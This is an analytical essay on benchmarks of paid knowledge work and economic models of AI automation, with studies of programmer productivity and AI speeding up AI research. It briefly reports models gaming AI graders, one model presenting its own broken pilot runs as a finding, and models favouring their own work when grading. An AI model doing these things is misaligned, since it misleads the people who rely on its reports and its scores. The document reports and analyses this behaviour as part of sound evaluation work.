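Ordering tomorrow's food takes a person a few minutes, so the length of the task can't explain why Mona sometimes fails to do it. A model rebuilding a program in MirrorCode has a single goal, and a failed test exposes a mistake within seconds. Mona has dozens of other things it could be doing and has to notice for itself that an order is due. If it buys the wrong food, the loss shows up days later and is hard to separate from the effects of the weather and the location. Slow feedback also limits training, since a café produces only 12 sets of monthly accounts a year.

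The NanoGPT contest shows that feedback isn't the only difficulty. Some work also depends on judging quality that no computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that takes much less than a week.

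AI systems are getting better at messy tasks, but it isn't clear whether the gap between their performance on messy and clean tasks is closing. In METR's 2025 paper, success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and cleaner halves of its tasks, which suggests a stable gap. But even the messier half was tidy compared with most jobs. OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their success rate on its four-to-eight-hour tasks in seven months, though these were still research and programming tasks.

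Other evidence suggests that the gap is growing. Redwood Research thinks that models' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work widens every month. But he compares OpenAI's results with an extrapolation of METR's chart, so the widening could partly reflect too steep an extrapolation. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improve.

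Clean and messy tasks have no common unit for measuring progress. Vending-Bench scores rose about tenfold in a year, and a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in the same period, but dollars from a simulated vending machine can't be compared with hours of programming. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions for predicting when AI will have large effects on society.

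Researchers could make the comparison by setting the same project in two versions, one with a full specification and automatic tests, and the other with a vague request from a client who answers emails the next day. People would have to do both versions as well, because vague instructions slow them down too. The gap would be closing if the difference between success rates on the two versions shrank from one model to the next. GDPval's well-defined professional tasks resemble the first version, and AA-Briefcase's month-long projects with thousands of disorganised files resemble the second, but the two tests don't share any projects.

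## Tests built from paid work

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A system would pass if it could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the share of those jobs it did acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his reasoning that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans do, including their jobs.

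Many researchers were unhappy with the Turing test by then. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005), in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, listed critics' complaints, including that the test was too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world. The employment test is just as behavioural, but most jobs involve more than conversation. Its score can also rise gradually, and it doesn't reward a machine for pretending to be human.

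The score depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. A system that could do only a cashier's work would cover about 0.1% of the occupations in the US government's classification but about 2% of American workers. Nilsson also argued that developers should raise the score by building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs, rather than by writing a separate program for each.

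Developers test systems on samples of paid work. Nobody has run Nilsson's employment test as he described it. That would mean placing a system in thousands of jobs for long enough to see how well it did them.

### Choosing the work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that OpenAI picked these occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

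Thirty tasks is a small sample of an occupation. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random and a system passed them all, the result would only just support a claim that the system can do 90% of the occupation's tasks. The experts also had to invent tasks that fit in a prompt and a few files, which leaves out much of what people do at work.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. On average, the projects took 29 hours, by the freelancers' estimates, and cost the client about $600, or roughly $21 an hour. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features. The creators kept only projects that judges could assess by looking or listening, so the index contains a lot of design, video and audio work and is a poor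 guide to how well AI can do bookkeeping.

*Agents' Last Exam* tests longer work in more fields. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that strong benchmark results haven't led to much economically meaningful use of AI in many professions, largely because the benchmarks don't measure sustained work. They recruited more than 250 experts to build tasks across the US government's list of occupations. The tasks cover 55 professional subfields (Snorkel AI, *Agents' Last Exam*, 2026). Every task must have an outcome that testers can verify, so scores are weak evidence of how well AI does work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

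AA-Briefcase has only four projects but covers each in more depth. Artificial Analysis, which also ran the humanoid robot test, built them with experts in data science, product management and corporate strategy from companies including Google and McKinsey. Each project lasts several weeks, with up to five tasks a week. The 91 tasks include producing financial models and board presentations.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP or from a government list of occupations. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, and point out that many tasks are not worth the price of the best model. Their benchmark, GDPx, therefore covers 11 fields, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it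 can't answer Nilsson's question, because most people work in the fields left out.

### What the system has to find out

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the prompt and attached files contain everything the system needs from the client and little else. This is fairly realistic for freelancers, who often know little about the client's business, but less so for office workers, who may have to find out which spreadsheet is current and what the finance director disliked about the last version. In both tests, the system also gets one prompt and submits one set of files, so it can't ask questions or show the client a draft.

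AA-Briefcase requires the system to search project files for the information it needs. Its projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). Some files contradict others, and some of a task's requirements appear only in the files. A system preparing a board presentation might have to notice that somebody had corrected a sales figure by email two weeks earlier.

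In AA-Briefcase, the model does each task in a separate run, without the work it submitted for earlier tasks, so the benchmark still doesn't test whether a system can work for a month. A bad forecast in the first week can't spoil the budget in the fourth, as an employee's might. The model also can't learn from its mistakes or a manager's comments, whereas Nilsson wanted systems that people could teach.

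The software available to the system matters too. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve programs like Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux computers some models were given, so those models had to use weaker alternatives. In another setup, models relied on a separate video generator that was bad at rendering text. The first evaluations also had a one-hour limit, for projects that had taken people several days. The testers later extended the limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

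### Who judges the result

On GDPval, experts in the occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Human graders agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, according to Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast.

A preference also doesn't show how bad the worst outputs are. The podcast reports that 2.7% of the AI's losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons in the first results, so roughly one task in 60 would contain such an error. For a worker doing one seven-hour task a day, that would be one every three months. Few employees would keep their jobs with that record, even if their work was usually excellent.

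In the Remote Labor Index, judges compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. AA-Briefcase uses a list of pass-or-fail checks and also compares models on the quality of their analysis and presentation. The checks identify polished reports that reach the wrong conclusion.

| Test | What counts as success | First results | Later results |
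|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 48% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026); over 95% (Claude Fable 5, by July 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Work passes every check on the task | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | Rankings only |
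| Agents' Last Exam | Work fully passes the task | 26.2% (GPT-5.5 in Codex, mid-2026) | Partial credit only |

In the first Remote Labor Index results, poor quality accounted for about 46% of the failures, and incomplete or malformed work for about 36%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more of the projects than earlier ones did, so the 4% in the table is out of date.

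Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* is the source for the 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, and it reports an average of 2.6% on the hardest tasks. Snorkel AI reports an average below 1% on those tasks. By either figure, agents almost never completed them when the exam came out.

Newer results for this exam include partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. If the 59.3% OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September used the same measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5%. This score can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 26.2%, because a system can earn partial credit on every task without finishing any.

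### How one model scored 95% and 3%

By July 2026, the human answer beat Claude Fable 5's in less than 5% of comparisons on GDPval. The same model passed every check on only about three of the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks (3%). Depending on which result they saw, readers might think that AI was ready to take over office work or nearly useless for it.

The two numbers differ partly because they measure different things. On GDPval, a report with two mistakes wins if the professional's report has three or is merely harder to read, while on AA-Briefcase a single mistake fails the task. The launch article gives no score for people, and they would probably also miss some of the checks, so 3% doesn't mean that Fable 5 did 3% as well as a human.

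All-or-nothing grading can't account for most of the gap, though, because partial credit would raise the scores a lot but still leave them far below 95%. On AA-Briefcase, the strongest group of models passed only about 55% of the checks that depended on the prompt alone, and on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

Having to find information across files explains some of the rest. The strongest models passed 55% of the checks that needed no searching, but only about 40% of those that required information from five or more files. This drop is significant, but the models failed nearly half of the checks even without searching, so the tasks must also be harder, or the checks stricter, than on GDPval. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted something unusable, whereas stronger ones more often missed some of the requirements.

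A comparison from February 2026 supports this. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has tasks in banking, consulting and law that take experts about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval tasks. Yet the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant documents with irrelevant ones and marks answers against a list of facts. However, Mercor also revised tasks to make them harder for models, so the irrelevant documents may not be the main reason for the low scores.

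Human experts graded the outputs for OpenAI's original GDPval results, but having experts read thousands of reports is slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval in which, as of February, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the outputs of different models. This version did not include the professionals' work, so it could show which model was best but not whether any of them was as good as a person.

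A model can learn to get high scores from an AI grader without doing what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra does this. That is one commentator's impression, but it is a good reason to check AI graders' scores against the judgments of people who would use the work. AI graders can also score work too low, for instance by rejecting a sound approach that the checklist doesn't cover.

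Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks models by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, so its latest results don't show how many tasks models now complete. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1811 points, 158 more than Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that lead would win about 71% of comparisons. That is clear progress over two months of releases, but both models could still fail at least one check on nearly every task.

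GDPx gives a more recent figure for long, difficult assignments. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that when the benchmark launched in November, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The finance tasks required models to search about 2,000 files on a fictional takeover of a snack company. Low scores therefore don't seem to be limited to AA-Briefcase, although GDPx deliberately includes very hard work.

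### Epoch AI tests its own job

Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index described earlier, has tested whether AI could do the work of its staff. In an early trial, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks like his own, and they failed all three. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI then built a larger set of tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round it published in October, which gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to one another's work.

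In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the items on the grading list. According to the paper, a person who submitted this work would have had to revise it or start again. The models may have met the easier items first, so they were not necessarily 65% of the way to automating the job.

One of Astra's mistakes shows why the missing items matter. It ran a pilot experiment on some language models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion. Fable 5.1 was weak at design. Despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style, it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a clean, simple one.

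*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to distrust AI graders. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

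The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, so a forecaster using only the index would have expected similar scores here. The 17-point gap could partly be luck, since there were only 11 tasks. Scoring 20% instead of 80% on one task lowers the average by more than five points, so about three such failures would produce the whole gap.

Still, the gap may reflect a real difference that the index misses. Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, where testers can verify every outcome, but did worse on Epoch AI's tasks, where staff judged the work. Claude models also hold the top six places on AA-Briefcase, and no OpenAI model is in the top 15. These results suggest that Astra is better at clearly defined work and Claude at messy work, but the pattern isn't consistent, because Astra also came first in late November on GDPx, which has plenty of messy files.

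The result that "None of the models met the standard on any task" also understates what AI can do. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task for the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. To measure progress, Epoch AI would need to report the share of all its work that models can do, including the tasks it has removed.

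### Help, projects and jobs

A high score on GDPval is good evidence that a model can help with a task once somebody has defined it and gathered the material. That person still has to check the result, because an answer that graders prefer can contain a serious error. Brand and Burnham similarly expect that, even if models reached the top of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, professionals would keep working but spend more of their time delegating and checking work.

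The Remote Labor Index is better evidence about whole projects, because the AI has to deliver exactly what a client paid for. A score of 80% would mean AI could produce what many freelancers deliver, at least in design and media. It would not show that clients could do without freelancers, who may spend an hour finding out what a client wants before writing the brief. Agents' Last Exam could support similar claims about projects in more fields, but only if developers report full passes as well as partial credit.

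A full pass on AA-Briefcase shows that a model can produce one usable piece of work from a company's disorganised records. Many full passes in the same project would suggest that it could do most of the project's written work. To show that it could run the project, the testers would have to have it build on its own earlier work, including any mistakes.

Epoch AI's study comes closest to testing a job, because the people who would use the work also grade it. But its 11 tasks cover only parts of several jobs at one small research organisation. Epoch AI also has high standards, so another employer might accept work that it would reject. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job would learn more by copying the study's method than from its scores.

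### What the samples leave out

In all of these tests, someone gives the system an assignment. At work, people also have to decide what is worth doing, and a good analyst may save a company more by dropping a pointless report than by writing it well. Models can make such choices when asked. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects. It will take months to find out whether that was a good choice, and such delays are one reason benchmarks rarely include these decisions.

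The tests also leave out most dealings with other people. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts of Justified Posteriors, argues that a lot of knowledge work is social coordination, and that automating reports and presentations wouldn't automate the meetings. An account manager might win a contract because a customer has trusted them for ten years, and preparing the quote, as a GDPval task requires, is a small part of that. A test could include simulated colleagues and customers who remember how the system treated them, but simulated customers have no money to lose. Trials in real workplaces, such as the AI-run shop and café, avoid this problem but are slow and hard to compare.

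Accountability is even harder to test, because it is only partly an ability. A grader can measure how often a system makes mistakes in a set of accounts, and whether it admits them. But an auditor who signs those accounts can lose their licence or be sued if the accounts are wrong. A model that made fewer mistakes than the auditor would still need a person or a company to take that risk.

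## From passing tests to replacing knowledge workers

A good score on a test of paid work supports a forecast that AI will replace a knowledge worker only if four further claims hold. The system has to do the task as well on the job as in the test. It has to do the job's other tasks too. It has to cost less than the worker and be at least as dependable. Employers also have to adopt it. A forecaster who is 80% confident in each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident in all four (0.8⁴).

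| Step | What can fail |
|---|---|
| From the tested task to the same task on the job | Files are missing, the software differs, or nobody has written down what the client wants |
| From one task to the whole job | A few tasks still need a person, and they may take most of the time |
| From the whole job to a cheaper, dependable worker | Running and checking the system costs more than the wages it saves |
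| From a dependable worker to adoption | Customers or regulators object, or the firm would have to reorganise first |

Even when AI speeds up a task at work, the employer may gain less than the time saved would imply. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, partly because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. For example, an analyst might now make 20 charts in the time one used to take, even though the firm may have needed only one.

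The tasks that AI can't do may be the ones that take the most time. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which examines automated reviews inside organisations, points out that success on routine cases doesn't measure how much work the remaining cases involve. Suppose an insurer handles 90 simple claims that take ten minutes each and ten disputed ones that take two hours each. A system that settles every simple claim deals with 90% of the claims but saves only 43% of the hours.

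Economists often estimate an occupation's exposure to AI by rating its tasks one at a time. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that this can misidentify the jobs at risk, because the order of the tasks matters. If AI can do three consecutive steps of a six-step job, a person hands the work over once and takes it back once. If those three steps alternate with steps that need a person, the person has to hand the work over three times, and brief the AI and check its work each time.

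A job may survive even if AI can be trained to do it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by how easily developers could train a system to do them through trial and error, but says its index doesn't predict employment. Automation is only worthwhile if the wages saved cover the cost of building the training environment, and cheaper output may increase demand. If AI halves the labour needed for each market report and clients order twice as many, the firm needs as many people as before.

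### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If AI makes 90% of a ten-day project instant, the other 10% still takes a day, so the project goes ten times faster at most. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster instead of instantly, the whole project goes only 5.3 times faster. Once the automated share is nearly instant, speeding it up further barely shortens the project, whereas cutting the remaining work from 10% to 5% raises the maximum speedup from ten times to twenty.

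A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". A lawyer who no longer reads routine documents could spend the day on strategy. But if each case needs only a tenth of the labour, a law firm needs ten times as many cases to keep all its lawyers busy, unless they spend longer on each one. Gans accepts that some might have less work.

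Errors accumulate in a similar way. A project of ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). For the whole project to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A person can check the steps and correct mistakes, but checking adds to the work that AI hasn't sped up.

### Weak links

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks that all contribute to output. In its simplest form, their formula is:

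Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is below one, so every task is essential. Within a task, however, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

With σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Ten tasks with an output of 10 each give a total of 1. If machines make the output of nine tasks limitless, the total rises to 10, the output of the remaining task. Economists call such a task a weak link.

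The gain depends heavily on σ. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show that output rises by a factor of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1)) when the automated part of production becomes limitless. θ is the percentage by which output grows when the automated part grows by 1%. In a competitive market, θ roughly equals that part's share of costs.

| Elasticity σ | Limit if the automated part was 50% of costs | Limit if it was 90% of costs |
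|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

These figures hold the amount of human work on the remaining tasks fixed. People whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining ones, which raises the limits. Even so, two people who agree about what AI can do could expect very different economies if one thinks σ is 0.25 and the other thinks it is 0.8.

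Jones and Tonetti use their model to explain past growth in the United States. They estimate that machines have improved at automated tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in which years, and they call this way of measuring automation "heroic".

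They then simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, runaway growth begins, but not until around 2060. Both simulations include a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. The runaway growth starts only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

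*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes these bottlenecks. Some optimists, though, disagree mainly about timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, which would meet the growth definition of transformative AI, because he or she expects automation to come earlier than the model allows. The model can't settle when automation will come, since its speed of automation is taken from history. It does show that growth could stay ordinary for years even after AI has passed a long list of tests.

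### The O-ring account

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in 1993. In this model, the qualities of a project's steps multiply:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If any step has a quality of zero, the whole project is worthless. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling one step's quality offsets halving another's, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one. But if each q is a probability of success, it can't exceed 1, so excellent work on other steps can't fully make up for a bad one. Adding more workers to a step can't make up for low quality either, just as three careless surgeons can't replace one good one.

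This makes the remaining human work more valuable as machines improve. In the ten-step project above, perfecting one step while the others stay at 95% raises the overall chance of success by about three percentage points, from 60% to 63%. If AI has already perfected the other nine, perfecting the last step adds five points.

Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that automation gives workers more time for their remaining tasks. Suppose a worker splits ten hours equally among five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the five qualities. Output is then 2⁵, or 32. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker has 2.5 hours for each of the other four, and output rises to about 78. Output more than doubles even though the machine is no better than the worker was. The example probably overstates the gain, because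 extra hours usually improve work less and less, but it shows how partial automation can raise a worker's pay.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. But this dependence protects workers only while some essential task still needs them. Gans notes that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect, because the employer then has an alternative to employing workers.

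Who benefits also depends on which tasks software takes over. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on the expertise a job requires. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify, and pay may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while pay falls.

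### What happened to programmers

Programming is the best place to check these models, because AI tools arrived there early and software development leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts.

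Among active developers, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with use. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 46% to AI, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones and included proportionally more new features, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work to meet the target.

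The bottleneck moved to code review. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from about 39%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

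This setting was unusually favourable because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools. Even there, the gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

Demirer and colleagues looked further down the production line, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The effects of using all the tools, including agents that work alone, shrank at each stage:

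| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30% |

The pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, the most restrictive row of the earlier table. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

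The drop from 180% to 30% is good evidence that writing code was only part of the work. It is weaker evidence about the value of AI to firms, because the data leave out software that companies build for their own use. Developers may also use AI for dozens of small experiments they never intend to release.

Some studies may understate the gains from AI. In a 2025 METR trial, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. In the follow-up (METR, 2026), 30% to 50% of developers left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the follow-up was missing the tasks on which AI probably helped most.

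None of these studies measured whether firms needed fewer programmers. Together they suggest that AI had passed the first step in the chain for programming, but people still did enough of the remaining work to limit the result.

### Tacit knowledge and learning on the job

One reason sceptics think the later steps will take much longer is that people know more than they can put into words, which economists call Polanyi's paradox. For example, an experienced account manager can sense that a customer is about to leave without being able to explain how, and an exam can't test for a rule that nobody has written down.

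Language models are a partial answer, because they learn from examples. They can write a good polite refusal even though nobody gave them a complete set of rules for it. But this works only if the examples exist. The web contains millions of polite refusals and nothing about why a particular firm's finance director distrusts its sales forecasts. An employer could give a system years of emails and recorded meetings, though the models' results on AA-Briefcase suggest that having the files isn't enough.

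The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly argued that an employee is valuable after six months largely because of what they have learned on the job, whereas a language model starts each session with the same abilities. In a 2025 essay, he compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, which would not teach anyone to play however good the notes were.

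According to Wiblin, Patel's interviews shaped much of the industry's thinking in the autumn of 2025. They suggested that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became about a hundred times more reliable, learned continually or gained some other major improvement. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop". Claude Opus 4.5 came out the next month, and by December Karpathy felt further behind as a programmer than ever. Tens of thousands of others reported they could leave agents to do substantial projects on their own.

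Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning in that period. He thinks delegation began to save time because the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough. As in the ten-step project, a small improvement in reliability at each step greatly increases the chance of finishing the whole task.

So a lack of on-the-job learning didn't stop agents from becoming useful, but programming may be a special case. Most of what a new programmer needs to know is in the code, and tests quickly reveal a misunderstanding. At the company He and colleagues studied, output also kept growing as developers gained experience with AI, so people may have done much of the on-the-job learning. Patel's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt that agents can replace workers, though it was wrong about whether they would be useful.

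### Adoption and responsibility

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will spread slowly, because people, organisations and laws change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors. Owners at first only replaced the steam engine, and the large gains came after they redesigned the building and the work around the new motors.

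Firms can also redesign work around AI, sometimes quickly. The company in He and colleagues' study moved much of its code review to machines within months. In Gans's example, a hospital where AI begins to read scans could combine the radiologist's remaining work with monitoring the AI, or split the two between specialists. New firms don't have to redesign anything, and the larger gains in newer code suggest that they might benefit sooner than old ones. A system that could take instructions by email like a remote employee would require less reorganisation.

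Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annual rate of 700% in the first half of 2026. But firms can buy AI subscriptions quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the changes that have to follow. Programming is also an easy case, since programmers like new tools and don't need a regulator's permission to use them. Hospitals and courts will probably adopt AI more slowly.

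Responsibility, like that of the auditor who signs a company's accounts, is harder to hand over to an AI system than the work itself, and clients may insist that a person keeps it. But a company could accept liability for its system and insure against mistakes, as the owners of driverless cars do. The responsible person also need not do all the work. If a lawyer can check in one hour a contract that used to take ten hours to write, nine-tenths of the hours will disappear even if the law requires a lawyer to sign every contract.

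That only works if the person actually checks the work. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without writing a comment. Some of those approvals no doubt followed careful reading, but as volume grows, reviewers will be more tempted to approve changes without looking. Regulators who want a person to remain responsible may have to limit how much each person can approve, which would make human approval a bottleneck of the kind the weak-link model describes.

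### A shortcut through AI research

Instead of having to replace workers job by job, as assumed so far, AI might need to be good at only one job, AI research, and could then help build systems to do the rest. In the discussion of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, Barnett describes this as the view that a minimal "seed AI" could improve itself into something far more capable. He rejected it in 2022, saying AI would have to automate a wide range of labour to transform the world, and that doing well on a few benchmarks was a long way from that.

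There is now some evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

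Anthropic's own figures support this. By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. According to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude's share was over 90% in September. The company also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, quoted by Zvi, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automating it by the end of that year. Progress will be slower than that if Claude took on the easiest research first.

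People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, and The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered those informal polls very weak evidence. But a large gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If the steps that take up half of a research project's time became instant and the rest didn't change, the project would go only twice as fast.

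An eightfold increase in code is similarly hard to interpret. In a July note, METR (2026) worked through what it could mean. If code and other research work are strong complements, researchers must have become at least 23 times faster at coding and moved much of their time to other work. That would make them about 2.75 times as productive overall. If code can easily substitute for other work, they may be writing only 4.2 times as much code per hour and spending nearly twice as much of their time on it.

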